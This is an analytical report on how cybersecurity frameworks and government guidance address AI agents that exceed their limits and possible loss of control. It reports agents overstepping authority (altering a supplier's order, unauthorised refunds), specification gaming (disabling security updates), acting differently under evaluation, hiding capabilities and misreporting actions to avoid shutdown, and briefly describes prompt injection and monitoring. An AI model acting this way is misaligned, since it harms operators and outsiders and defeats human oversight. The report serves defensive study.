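# Cybersecurity frameworks for advanced AI systems: how far they cover loss of control and how ready they are for wide deployment

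## Security frameworks, loss of control and what readiness means

A cybersecurity framework is a set of outcomes or measures that an organisation uses to manage security risk. Governments, standards bodies and companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have published many frameworks for advanced AI systems, the general-purpose models that write text and software and increasingly operate computers by themselves. Most of these frameworks deal with attackers who want to steal, corrupt or trick a model. A smaller, newer group deals with systems that break their operators' limits without an attacker's involvement. The worst form of this problem is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably constrain, correct or stop an AI system in time to prevent serious harm.

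Until recently, loss of control was mostly a theoretical concern. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) describes a series of events, disclosed by leading developers between May and September 2026, in which their systems exceeded approved limits. A United Nations scientific panel treated the largest case as an early warning of loss of human control. It is now important to know whether existing frameworks cover such events, and whether their measures would hold once many ordinary organisations run the same systems.

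### What a framework contains

One widely used general framework is the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2024) wrote for organisations of any size or sector. It lists outcomes, which NIST warns "are not a checklist of actions to perform", and leaves each organisation to decide how to reach them. At the highest level, it groups the outcomes into six functions. The examples in the right-hand column are for an imaginary company that uses AI to handle its invoices.

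| Function | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | The organisation sets its strategy, policy and responsibilities for security risk | A named manager decides which tasks the AI system may do |
| Identify | The organisation understands its assets, suppliers and risks | Staff keep a list of every database the system can reach |
| Protect | Safeguards make harm less likely and less severe | The system's account can read invoices but cannot pay them |
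| Detect | Staff find and analyse possible attacks and compromises | An alert goes out when the system contacts an unknown server |
| Respond | Staff act on an incident and contain its effects | An engineer suspends the account and preserves the logs |
| Recover | Staff restore the affected assets and operations | The company replaces altered records from a backup |

An organisation governs, identifies, protects and detects continuously, and keeps its means of response and recovery ready. NIST draws the six functions as a wheel with Govern in the middle, because decisions about policy and responsibility shape the other five.

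Each function divides into categories, and each category into narrower outcomes. One category under Protect covers access control and includes least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task needs. A security control is a single safeguard that helps achieve an outcome. In the invoice example, it is the setting that blocks payments. NIST links its outcomes to lists of possible controls, but each organisation chooses which to use and is responsible for how well they are implemented. Two companies can both report that they practise least privilege even if one has set its permissions carelessly.

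An organisation needs a risk assessment to choose controls sensibly. The assessment sets out what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much damage it would do. NIST lists risk assessment as a separate category under Identify. Some assessments describe the risk in words, while others estimate it numerically. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts make numerical estimates by breaking a threat into steps, giving each step a probability and combining the probabilities. If an intruder has a one-in-two chance of getting into a network, then a one-in-five chance of reaching the payment system, then a one-in-ten chance of escaping notice, the attack has a one-in-a-hundred chance of succeeding. For ordinary cyberattacks, analysts can draw these probabilities from decades of records.

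Security specialists have long classified damage by whether it harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only the right people can read information, so the theft of a customer list violates it. Integrity means that nobody has altered information or a system without authority, as happens when someone falsifies a bank balance. Availability means that information and systems work when people need them, which is what a hospital loses when it is locked out of its own files. US law defines a cybersecurity incident mainly as an event that unlawfully endangers one of the three, but also includes violations of security policies and acceptable-use rules.

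### Why AI agents strain ordinary security

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that carries out many steps towards a goal with little supervision. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes an agent as at least one model plus scaffolding, the software that gives the model its tools. Larger systems contain several sub-agents and more software to coordinate them.

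The three agencies write "SI agent", where "SI" stands for "super intelligence". On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with this term in the executive branch, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In the technology industry the term usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but the order applies it to everything that the US Code already calls artificial intelligence, as Giella (2026) shows in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Federal guidance on "SI" therefore concerns the AI systems that companies already use. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. Existing legal definitions remain in place for now, as Dickey notes in *AI by any other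 name?*. Federal websites mix the two terms, Giella found, and California's governor has told state agencies to keep the old one.

Agents weaken several assumptions behind ordinary security work, including the assumption that a program that behaved well yesterday will do the same today. An agent can act differently on two runs of the same task, so a test only samples its behaviour and can miss rare failures that appear in wide deployment. Suppose an agent oversteps its limits once in every thousand runs. A trial of a hundred runs would find no breaches about nine times in ten, but a company that then ran the agent ten thousand times should expect about ten.

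Agents also choose their own steps. An engineer who grants permissions to a payroll program knows roughly what it will do, whereas an agent's operator knows the goal but often learns only afterwards which steps the agent took. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the second *International AI Safety Report* that an agent's failure can do harm before a person can intervene, that errors can spread from one agent to another, and that agents built on the same model may fail in the same way. The last possibility matters for frameworks that rely on one agent to catch another's mistakes.

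Agents' skill is also a security risk. NIST, NSA and CISA tell organisations to design security controls on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit vulnerabilities and misconfigured settings. Ordinary business software does not do this. A permissions mistake that no employee had noticed is no longer harmless when a capable agent can exploit it.

Established security measures are still useful. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) cites experts who hold that people can test language models and largely control them with familiar security measures and policy choices. Some evidence supports them. Bouke examined 22 incidents and found that in 20 of them the environment had let the agent's out-of-scope action take effect, so tighter boundaries would plausibly have prevented much of this. The figure probably overstates the case for boundaries, though,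 because attempts that a boundary stops are less likely to appear in published incident reports. It also doesn't show whether the boundaries that would have sufficed in 2026 will suffice for more capable agents.

### Target, tool and source

An AI system can play three parts in a security event, and much of the difference between frameworks lies in which part they address.

An AI system can be the target of an attack. In a prompt injection, for instance, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or database, and an agent that reads them follows them against its user's wishes. Bengio and colleagues call such attacks particularly hard to defend against because the instructions arrive in material that neither the user nor the developer controls.

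An AI system is a tool when an attacker uses it against something else. In December 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reported new federal guidance for government agencies and critical infrastructure that face such attacks.

An AI agent can also be the source of the trouble, when it acts without instructions. For example, an agent with access to a company's accounts might make a payment that nobody authorised. The US agencies call a serious breach of this kind a "control incident".

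Defences that work for one part do not always work as well for another. Much of classical security aims to keep intruders out or to detect them when they use someone else's password. When the agent itself is the threat, it is already inside the system, with a valid account from its operator. Strong perimeter defences therefore help little, while narrow permissions, close monitoring and a quick way to stop the agent help more.

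A single event can involve both an agent acting uninstructed and an ordinary cybersecurity incident. If an agent breaks into another company's computers without being told to, the agent is the source of the incident and those computers are the target. To the victim, an agent that misbehaves because of a prompt injection may look exactly like one that misbehaves unprompted. But NIST, NSA and CISA treat the injected agent as instructed by the attacker, so they exclude it from their category of uninstructed behavior. Without logs of both what the agent read and what it did, investigators may not be able to tell which framework applies.

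### What counts as loss of control

Older security writing often uses "loss of control" for things unrelated to AI. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, found it used in cybersecurity for unauthorised access to personal data and in the car industry for a vehicle that leaves its driver's intended path. Writers on AI disagree about how capable a system must be for the term to apply, whether it means losing control or merely oversight, and whether people can get back what they lose.

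In the broad usage, an agent that exceeds its authority counts as a loss of control. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) defines loss of control as an agent taking an action outside the set its operator authorised, where the action changes something in the external world and no safeguard interrupts the change. Evaluators can apply this definition mechanically. Intentions and blocked attempts do not count. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which Stix and colleagues quote, also includes a system that operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) is broader still, and treats some control as already lost when people fail to set a goal, or fail to sense, decide or intervene well enough to reach it.

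Bengio and colleagues define loss of control much more strictly. AI systems must operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. They call these scenarios hypothesised and distinguish them from the unwanted behaviour of present systems. Such a scenario would require capabilities sufficient to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that provides the opportunity. Their section excludes "passive" loss of control, in which people gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that their own control weakens. In February 2026, before the summer's incidents, they judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, though not at the level required.

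*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the same strict definition to limit emergency planning to catastrophic and existential risks, which require a different level of urgency from other failures.

Other definitions fall in between. Stix and colleagues sort scenarios by severity and by how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They call mild, easily contained scenarios "deviation". "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, while "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. The strict category is narrower than the definition used by Bengio and colleagues, which also includes cases where recovery is possible but extremely costly. Carlucci and colleagues, who study agents inside AI companies, base their definition on time. They say control is lost when controllers can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse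 or halt an agent's changes before serious harm follows. This definition, extended beyond AI companies, is the most useful working one for judging security frameworks because it depends on things a framework can influence, such as how fast an alarm reaches someone with the power to act.

A small case shows how much the definitions differ. An agent that answers customers' complaints issues a $200 refund without permission, and a clerk notices and reverses it the next morning. *The Missing Boundary* counts this as loss of control. Stix and colleagues would presumably classify it as deviation, and neither Carlucci and colleagues nor Bengio and colleagues would count it as loss of control. If a spending limit had stopped the refund, even *The Missing Boundary* would not count it.

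The choice of definition therefore determines what can serve as evidence. Under the broad definition, researchers can use Bouke's incidents and his audit of 102 safety evaluations of agents to study how often breaches occur and which safeguards stop them. Under the strict definition, there are no cases to study. Carlucci and colleagues put the historical rate of catastrophic loss of control at zero and note that no established method exists for dividing the path to it into steps with probabilities, so its likelihood can't be calculated by multiplying those probabilities, as it can for network intrusions. Evidence then has to come indirectly from tests of capabilities and propensities, analysis of how safeguards could fail, and smaller incidents treated as warnings. How much a small incident reveals about a large one is disputed. Stix and colleagues worry that officials will raise false alarms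 over minor events or miss the early signs of major ones.

Even broad evidence needs careful reading. Bouke writes the chance that an agent's out-of-scope action takes effect at a given step as

*e* = *a* × *b*

where *a* is the chance that the agent makes an out-of-scope attempt and *b* the chance that the environment lets the attempt take effect. Take an agent that makes such an attempt in 10% of its steps, behind a boundary that stops nine attempts in ten. Its rate of breaches is 1%. An agent that makes the attempt in 1% of its steps, with no boundary at all, has the same rate. Move the first agent to a company with no boundary and, if its behaviour stays the same, its rate rises tenfold. Bouke cautions that behaviour may well not stay the same, because what an agent attempts depends partly on what its surroundings offer. A low rate in a developer's own laboratory is thus weak evidence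 about the same agent elsewhere, unless the developer also reports the attempts that failed.

### Judging readiness

Whether a framework is ready for wide deployment depends on whether it covers the risk, whether its measures are in place, whether anyone has shown that they work, and whether there are independent checks.

Coverage depends partly on wording. NIST states that its six functions apply to AI systems, and an organisation can adapt most of them to cover an agent that oversteps its limits. But the summary of the Detect function refers to "cybersecurity attacks and compromises", and an agent that misuses its own valid account is not clearly either, although the longer description also mentions anomalies and other adverse events. Coverage also depends on the intended reader. NIST, NSA and CISA write mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and say only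 that the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy them.

A published framework is evidence of what an organisation intends to do. NIST's profiles provide a way to find out what it does in practice. A current profile records the outcomes the organisation achieves now, a target profile records the outcomes it wants, and the difference between them is the work still to do. An organisation that publishes only its target profile does not show which of those outcomes it already achieves.

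Measures that are in place can still fail. Carlucci and colleagues report that delays in monitoring and intervention can make otherwise sound controls ineffective. For example, a shutdown switch is of little use if the alarm sounds after the damage is done. Drills, staged attacks and the handling of real incidents give better evidence that a control works than a description of it does. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so an AI's good behaviour in an evaluation may not carry over.

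Outside checking matters because the company that builds a system usually also designs the tests, interprets them and profits from the release. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to work with independent auditors and evaluators. But an auditor who sees only published documents can't check much. Carlucci and colleagues found that outsiders may be unable to verify responsibilities and feedback loops from public frameworks. Auditors also need access to logs, staff and tests that went badly.

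The answers can differ between deployments of the same agent. Its developer may have engineers monitoring it around the clock, while a small firm that rents it may have one administrator who reads the alerts only on Monday mornings.

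## Official frameworks for protecting AI systems from attack

A small firm with one administrator will probably take its security rules for AI from a public standard, or from a supplier that follows one. The best-known standards come from NIST, the British government and the European standards bodies. These standards adapt ordinary cybersecurity to AI and focus mainly on attackers. Most are voluntary, and several of the most detailed are still drafts as of December 2026.

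Two broader frameworks cover AI management as a whole. NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide to using AI responsibly. Under its four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, an organisation assigns responsibility, works out what a system is for and whom it could harm, measures the risks and acts on them. For security risks, NIST refers readers to its Cybersecurity Framework. NIST (2026) released a draft of the successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, on 9 December. According to *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* (gHale, 2026), the draft keeps the core recommendations of the 2023 version and is meant to be easier to use.

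The other is ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work. Outside auditors can certify an organisation against it. A certificate shows that a company has a process for deciding what its agents may do, but it is little evidence that a particular agent stays within those limits.

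### The Cyber AI Profile

Neither framework sets out which tasks a security team should do first. NIST does this through community profiles, which apply the Cybersecurity Framework to one setting and rank the framework's outcomes by urgency. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, drafted such a profile for AI. It is for any organisation that builds AI, uses it or faces attackers who use it, from a restaurant that forecasts demand to a power grid that balances loads. The authors assume that the organisation already has a cybersecurity programme and cover only what AI changes. They divide the subject into three focus areas.

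The Secure focus area covers protecting the AI systems that an organisation uses, including their models, agents, prompts, training data and suppliers. Megas and colleagues give AI its own focus area because its behaviour and weaknesses are harder to predict, verify and diagnose than those of other software. Some weaknesses are inherent in the model or its training data, so they are difficult to fix even after they are found.

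Defend covers using AI to protect the organisation. An AI tool can sort thousands of alerts, suggest what to do during an attack or draft the incident report afterwards. Some security teams are trying out groups of agents that look for attacks, act against them and check one another's work.

Thwart is about attackers who use AI. They can write more convincing fraudulent emails, fake a manager's voice, produce new forms of malware or have AI agents carry out several phases of a break-in. The draft focuses mainly on the speed and scale of these attacks, because defenders may not be able to respond within their usual time.

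The Cybersecurity Framework has 106 narrow outcomes, which NIST calls subcategories. The draft proposes a priority for each subcategory in each focus area, based on urgency rather than difficulty. A 1 means high priority, and an organisation should typically deal with it first. A 2 means moderate priority. A 3 means "foundational", which Megas and colleagues stress is not the same as low. They call the ranking subjective, based on expert opinion and observations in the field, and expect organisations to change it to suit their circumstances. Where AI raises no special issue, the draft notes that standard cybersecurity practices apply.

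For example, outcome GV.OC-05 under Govern is that an organisation understands and communicates which outcomes, capabilities and services it depends on. For all three areas, the draft notes that AI output is unpredictable and that organisations need guardrails and backup plans, then gives separate advice for each area. The right-hand column applies the advice to the imaginary company that uses an agent for its invoices.

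| Focus area | Priority | Advice in the draft | At the invoice company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 1 | Identify the business outcomes that rely on AI and tell the relevant teams. Make sure users can recognise mistakes and know what to do about them | The finance staff know that supplier payments depend on the agent, and can process invoices by hand if it fails |
| Defend | 2 | Identify the defences that rely on AI. Use human checks and confidence thresholds before acting on its output | The security team lists its AI alert-sorting tool, and a person reviews any alert about which the tool is unsure |
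| Thwart | 3 | Standard cybersecurity practices apply | The company keeps its ordinary list of the services it depends on |

These priorities are sensible. A company that has handed its payments to an agent needs to know that it depends on the agent before anything goes wrong, whereas an attacker's use of AI does not change what the company depends on. The order differs for other outcomes. For the outcome on how much risk an organisation will accept, Thwart has priority 1 and the other areas have priority 2, because new kinds of attack may call for a new tolerance. For the outcome on legal duties, Defend has priority 1 and the others have priority 3, largely because AI could help staff with compliance work. Readers therefore cannot tell from the number alone whether a high priority reflects a danger or an opportunity.

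The draft came out on 16 December 2025, and the comment period closed on 30 January 2026. *Reflections from the Second NIST Cyber AI Profile Workshop* reports more than 1,400 comments from the comment period and a workshop that January. Three online working sessions followed in April and May. NIST has since renamed the project, and the *Cyber SI Profile* page lists its status as "Reviewing Comments". NIST still has to publish an initial public draft and a final version, and it warned that much could change.

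### Control overlays for AI

The Profile ranks outcomes, but an administrator also needs to know which safeguards to put in place. NIST keeps a large catalogue of security and privacy controls, Special Publication 800-53, which US federal agencies and many companies use. NIST has also drawn up baselines, which are ready-made sets of controls from the catalogue for systems of low, moderate and high impact. An overlay adapts a baseline to a particular technology or setting. It can add, remove or modify controls and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open. NIST has already written overlays for industrial equipment and high-performance computing.

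Suppose a control requires an organisation to review each account's privileges at an interval the organisation chooses. An office might review its employees' accounts once a year. An overlay for AI agents could set the interval at a week and add a note that the reviewer should compare the agent's permissions with the tasks it performed.

NIST began work on overlays for AI in 2025 under the name Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes five situations:

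- an organisation uses or adapts generative AI, such as a chat assistant;
- an organisation uses or fine-tunes predictive AI, for example to screen job applications or assess borrowers;
- an organisation uses a single AI agent;
- an organisation uses several agents that work together;
- a developer builds AI systems and needs to protect the development process.

For each case, NIST plans to describe the situation, assess its risks, choose and adapt controls, and compare them with those the organisation already has. For this last step, NIST's outline for predictive AI (2026) assumes that the organisation has already put the moderate baseline in place, and asks reviewers whether this is the right starting point. The moderate baseline has hundreds of controls. A federal agency may well have them, but a small firm that rents an agent probably does not, so an overlay would add to controls that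 the firm lacks.

The work is at an early stage. In October 2026 NIST renamed the project, replacing "AI" with "super intelligence". The only drafts listed on its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* page, updated on 20 October, are a concept paper from August 2025 and the predictive-AI outline from January 2026. NIST plans five reports, one of which will cover both single and multiple agents. That overlay would be the most useful for addressing loss of control, but NIST has listed no draft of it.

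The overlays will also draw on NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft update that focuses on attacks against agents, with comments open until 18 December. The update should help the overlay writers describe how an attacker might hijack an agent, though it is less likely to help them with agents that nobody has hijacked.

### The British Code and its European successor

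The British government published its voluntary AI Cyber Security Code of Practice in January 2025. The code sets out thirteen principles covering an AI system from design to disposal, including securing the supply chain, testing the system, monitoring its behaviour and making people responsible for it. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* explains how developers and operators can meet each provision. The science ministry commissioned the guide and reviewed it with the National Cyber Security Centre.

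The guide works through four scenarios: an organisation that builds a chatbot on another company's model, a software company that trains a fraud detector, a developer that sells access to a large language model, and a small organisation that builds an openly available one. Its examples include a small shop, a law firm and a local council, which makes it more practical for ordinary organisations than NIST's drafts. The glossary defines agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, but none of the scenarios centres on one.

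The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) based a technical specification on the Code in 2025. It then turned the specification into a full European Standard, EN 304 223, which it announced in January 2026. The standard keeps the thirteen principles and is also voluntary. A buyer in another country can now ask a supplier to meet it without referring to British government policy.

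Checking the answer is harder for the buyer. Sotiropoulos left out any method for verifying that an organisation meets a provision, because standards bodies write separate specifications for this. The guide also accepts solutions other than its own examples, which helps a small developer with unusual software but makes suppliers harder to compare.

### The draft European standard for high-risk AI

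A second European document, the draft standard prEN 18282, may have more legal force. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing it to help providers of high-risk AI systems meet the cybersecurity requirements of the EU's AI Act. If the European Commission cites the final standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow it will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Omissions from the standard therefore matter more than omissions from a voluntary guide.

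CEN-CENELEC's May 2026 draft, *Artificial intelligence*, requires a provider to describe the system and its surroundings, identify weaknesses and threats, judge the risks, choose measures, test them and document the result, in that order. The main categories of weakness and threat are tampering with training data, tampering with the model, inputs that make the model err, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model itself. The draft includes measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each one.

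For example, an attacker might slip false records into the training data of a model that helps a bank decide on loans. The bank could prevent this by accepting data only from sources it has checked, and detect it by looking for records that do not fit the rest. It could respond by suspending the model and resolve the problem by retraining it on clean data. The draft uses "control" to mean limiting the consequences, so the bank might also cap the loans that the model can approve alone.

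In prEN 18282, CEN and CENELEC acknowledge that some techniques are immature. A provider that cannot reasonably use one may choose an alternative if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. CEN and CENELEC also leave conventional computer security to other standards, so a provider that followed only prEN 18282 could protect its training data but neglect the security of its servers.

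The draft went to national standards bodies for formal enquiry in May 2026, and publication is planned for January 2027. Until it is published, it is not a European Standard.

### When there is no attacker

To see how these documents handle loss of control, suppose the invoice company's agent cannot match an invoice to an order, so it enters the supplier's system and changes the order to match. Nobody told it to do this, and no attacker was involved. This case is far from catastrophic, but a framework that does not cover it is unlikely to cover a worse one of the same kind.

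| Document | Status in December 2026 | Closest passage | Its force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | 2023 version final and voluntary; version 2.0 in draft | Means to override or switch off a system that departs from its intended use | Recommended outcome |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Final; voluntary, with certification available | The organisation's own assessment of its AI risks | General requirement; the organisation decides whether the case matters |
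| Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft | Guardrails and backup plans, because AI output is unpredictable | Suggestion |
| Control overlays for AI | Concept paper and one outline | No draft on agents | Absent so far |
| UK Code and EN 304 223 | Final and voluntary | "Excessive agency"; limits on an AI system's permissions | Example of a threat in the UK guide; general requirement on permissions |
| prEN 18282 | Draft | Model flaws that result from too few constraints | Measures against flaws, within a definition that presumes exploitation |

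The clearest passage is in the oldest NIST document, the 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. Its Manage function includes an outcome in which an organisation has the means to override, disengage or deactivate an AI system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use, and has assigned responsibility for doing so. This outcome applies whether or not there is an attacker. But it sets no time limit, so the invoice company could satisfy it even if nobody used the switch until a day after the agent altered the order.

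prEN 18282 fits the case least well. CEN and CENELEC define cybersecurity for AI as resilience against "malicious third parties", and the example has none. They define an incident as an event that compromises, or could compromise, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the AI system or its assets. The agent is working normally and has damaged somebody else's records, so the provider could reasonably conclude that no incident has occurred under the standard, although the supplier has certainly had one.

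The draft's category of model flaws comes closer. A flaw can result from "insufficient constraints on model behaviour" and, according to a note, exists independently of external attacks. But the draft defines a flaw as a weakness that "is exploited" to compromise the system, and nobody exploited the agent's tendency to overstep. A cautious provider would treat that tendency as a flaw anyway, since an attacker might use it later, but another provider could read the same definition and do nothing. The gap would be less serious if other rules filled it, and CEN and CENELEC expressly leave human oversight to other requirements and standards.

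The British guide has a better term, "excessive agency", which Sotiropoulos defines as a situation in which an AI system can make decisions or take actions beyond its intended scope, which may lead to unintended consequences or misuse. This definition covers the invoice agent even before it does anything wrong, because it depends on what the system can do. The guide lists excessive agency among its examples of threats. The Code itself requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs for its function, and to check its logs for unexpected behaviour. An operator who followed both rules would have a fair chance of preventing the altered order, or at least of noticing it.

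In the Cyber AI Profile, the Secure focus area mostly covers AI as a target of attack, Thwart covers its use by attackers, and Defend covers its use in defence. None is specifically about agents that cause problems themselves, although Secure is broad enough to include them. The introduction mentions that AI can make mistakes, give confident wrong answers, leak data and be manipulated, but none of these describes very well an agent that competently does something nobody asked for. The draft refers readers to outside guidance on limiting the effects of unwanted behaviour, but the reference appears under the outcome on legal duties, where an engineer setting an agent's permissions may not look.

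NIST says the control overlays are meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users. The altered order clearly violates integrity, so an agent overlay could cover it without changing this purpose. It will do so only if the writers consider harm to outsiders as well as to the organisation that runs the agent.

### Whether existing controls are enough

These gaps might not matter much if ordinary security controls would stop the agent anyway, and the NIST team behind the overlays has argued something close to this. When it introduced the project, NIST wrote that the controls for AI are in many respects the same as for any software and did not need repeating. It wanted the overlays to cover only the controls that AI organisations must implement differently. OODA Loop's *NIST's AI guidance pushes cybersecurity boundaries* quotes Victoria Pillitteri, who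 presented the overlays at the January 2026 workshop, as calling AI systems "just smart software, fancy software with a little bit extra".

There are practical reasons for this position. Many organisations already use the SP 800-53 controls, and NIST has published procedures for assessing them. The slides from NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026) report that security chiefs were already overloaded and wanted help with priorities, and that the profession had asked NIST not to duplicate existing work. Two industry groups of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy also supported an AI profile that builds on the Cybersecurity Framework. A new system of controls would take years to write and staff would have to learn it, while agents are already in use.

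The invoice example and many of Bouke's incidents also support the argument. If the company had blocked the agent from all outside systems, the agent could not have altered the order, whatever its reasons.

Some of the objections came from within NIST. At the same workshop, Maia Hamin presented the work of the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. According to CAISI's slides, some of the risks of agents overlap with those of traditional software, while others come from combining a model's output with tools that can act on it. CAISI also warned of possible risks to public safety and national security as agents spread. Six days earlier, it had asked the public about gaps in existing cybersecurity approaches to agents, and about ways to constrain and monitor agents' access.

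NIST reports that workshop participants thought agents might need special treatment in all three focus areas of the Profile and wanted more examples involving agents. They also mentioned AI as a possible insider threat, a term security teams normally use for employees who abuse legitimate access. They did not settle who should be responsible for an AI system's security failures. Written commenters asked for guidance on systems with several agents and on the dangers of giving AI systems access to tools.

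The overlay team and CAISI disagree less than their slogans suggest. The overlay team says that controls will be "largely" similar, and CAISI accepts that there is overlap. They differ over how much work the "little bit extra" involves, and for agents it is probably a good deal. Logging, separate networks and the power to suspend an account work against an agent for the same reasons they work against an intruder. Least privilege is harder to apply, because an administrator has to know what access a task needs, and an agent chooses its steps as it goes. Permissions that are too narrow prevent the agent from doing useful work, but permissions broad enough for every route it might take may also allow serious damage.

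Ordinary permissions also tend to treat each action separately. Suppose a personnel agent may read salary records and send emails. Both permissions are reasonable, but a system that checks only whether the agent may use each tool will not stop it from emailing everyone's salary to the whole company. A human employee with the same permissions could do this too, but companies rely on employees to understand why they should not. With an agent, the company has to anticipate the problem and set a rule about which information may go where.

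Human approval can fill part of the gap. NIST found that participants still considered a person in the loop critical and the current standard for accountability. Approval works well for a few important decisions, such as payments above a certain amount. If an agent takes hundreds of small steps an hour, requiring approval for each one would either cause long delays or lead the reviewer to soon stop reading the requests.

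More detailed guidance could help with these decisions, but workshop participants disagreed about how much they wanted. Small organisations needed help with implementation, while others feared that specific advice would go out of date. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists both the Profile's stability over time and the demand for specific, risk-based guidance among the main themes. Keeping the Profile stable and putting more detailed guidance in overlays is a reasonable answer, provided that NIST finishes the overlays.

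Official views had shifted somewhat by the autumn. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA wrote that incidents caused by agents confirm the importance of traditional security but also raise new considerations. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people. The report includes both attacks and harm from an AI system's unintended actions in incident management, and lists an update to NIST's general incident-response guidelines as future work. Until that update and the agent overlay appear, a company that relies on SP 800-53 must decide for itself how often to review an agent's permissions, which combinations of tools to forbid and how quickly someone must be able to stop the agent.

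## Guidance for AI agents and for incidents they cause

In 2026 government agencies began to write guidance on AI agents that misbehave without an attacker's help. Six national cyber agencies advised organisations in May on how to adopt agents, and NIST, NSA and CISA followed in October with practices for incidents that agents cause. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed emergency plans for cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. The agencies start with much smaller events, such as an agent that deletes a log or contacts an outsider without permission.

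### Advice on adopting agents

CISA (2026) released the May guidance with the NSA and the national cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is for organisations that build, sell or run agents based on large language models. The six agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest checking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the task may be safer.

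NIST's staff disagreed about how much new security work agents require, and the six agencies partly agree with each side. The agencies want organisations to manage AI security within their existing frameworks instead of treating it as a separate discipline. But they warn that governance designed for people does not always work for agents, and that the tools and standards for securing agents are immature.

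The agencies sort the risks into five categories and illustrate each with a scenario.

| Category | What can go wrong | Scenario | Attacker involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or someone impersonates it | An intruder uses a purchasing agent's broad access to change contracts and approve payments | Yes |
| Design and configuration | The organisation checks permissions only once, or separates its agents poorly | An intruder takes over an add-on and exploits a support agent's outdated permissions | Yes |
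| Behaviour | An agent acts unexpectedly, causes harm or becomes exploitable | An insider asks an update agent to clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes them | Yes |
| Structure | Errors spread through connected agents and tools | Agents keep handing one another unclear tasks, then accept one another's mistakes as true | Possibly |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell which agent or decision caused an outcome | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and scattered logs hide the cause | No |

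The behaviour category comes closest to loss of control. In one of the agencies' examples, an agent whose goal is to keep a system running as much as possible turns off security updates to avoid restarts. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means achieving a goal in a way nobody wanted. The agencies also warn that agents can misread vague instructions, develop abilities their designers did not expect and behave differently during an evaluation. They write that some AI systems have given false information or hidden their true capabilities, and that an agent might misreport its actions to avoid a shutdown.

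None of these harms requires an attacker, so the guidance is broader than the draft European standard, which presumes a malicious third party. But in three of the five scenarios, including the one for behaviour risks, an intruder or a disloyal employee causes the harm. The agencies' passage on "rogue agents" is also about agents that an attacker has compromised, so a company that plans from these examples will prepare mainly for attackers.

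The agencies ask deployers to increase an agent's freedom in stages. The invoice company might first let its agent read invoices and suggest matches, then let it update the company's own records, and consider letting it make payments only if it had performed well. A strict reading of the low-risk rule might never allow the agent to make payments. An agent that is unsure what to do should stop and ask a person. The company should also prevent the agent from changing its own permissions or writing to the logs that record its actions.

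The agencies recommend monitoring an agent's final output and also recording the tools it uses, the information it retrieves and the decisions it makes. They also recommend checking whether its actions match its stated intentions, and using several independent monitoring systems that can check one another.

People should approve any action where a mistake would have serious consequences. The agencies' examples are resetting a system, deleting critical records and sending data out of the network. Designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. If a coding agent constantly fetches software and documentation from outside servers, a company could approve a short list of servers in advance and require a person's decision only for the others.

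The guidance recommends more than a hundred practices but, unlike NIST's Cyber AI Profile, does not rank them by urgency. A small firm could not carry out all of them. The agencies also concede that gaps in current tests make it "nearly impossible" to validate agents' security reliably. This is the best argument for the low-risk rule, because an organisation can limit the damage an agent could do even if nobody can show that the agent is safe.

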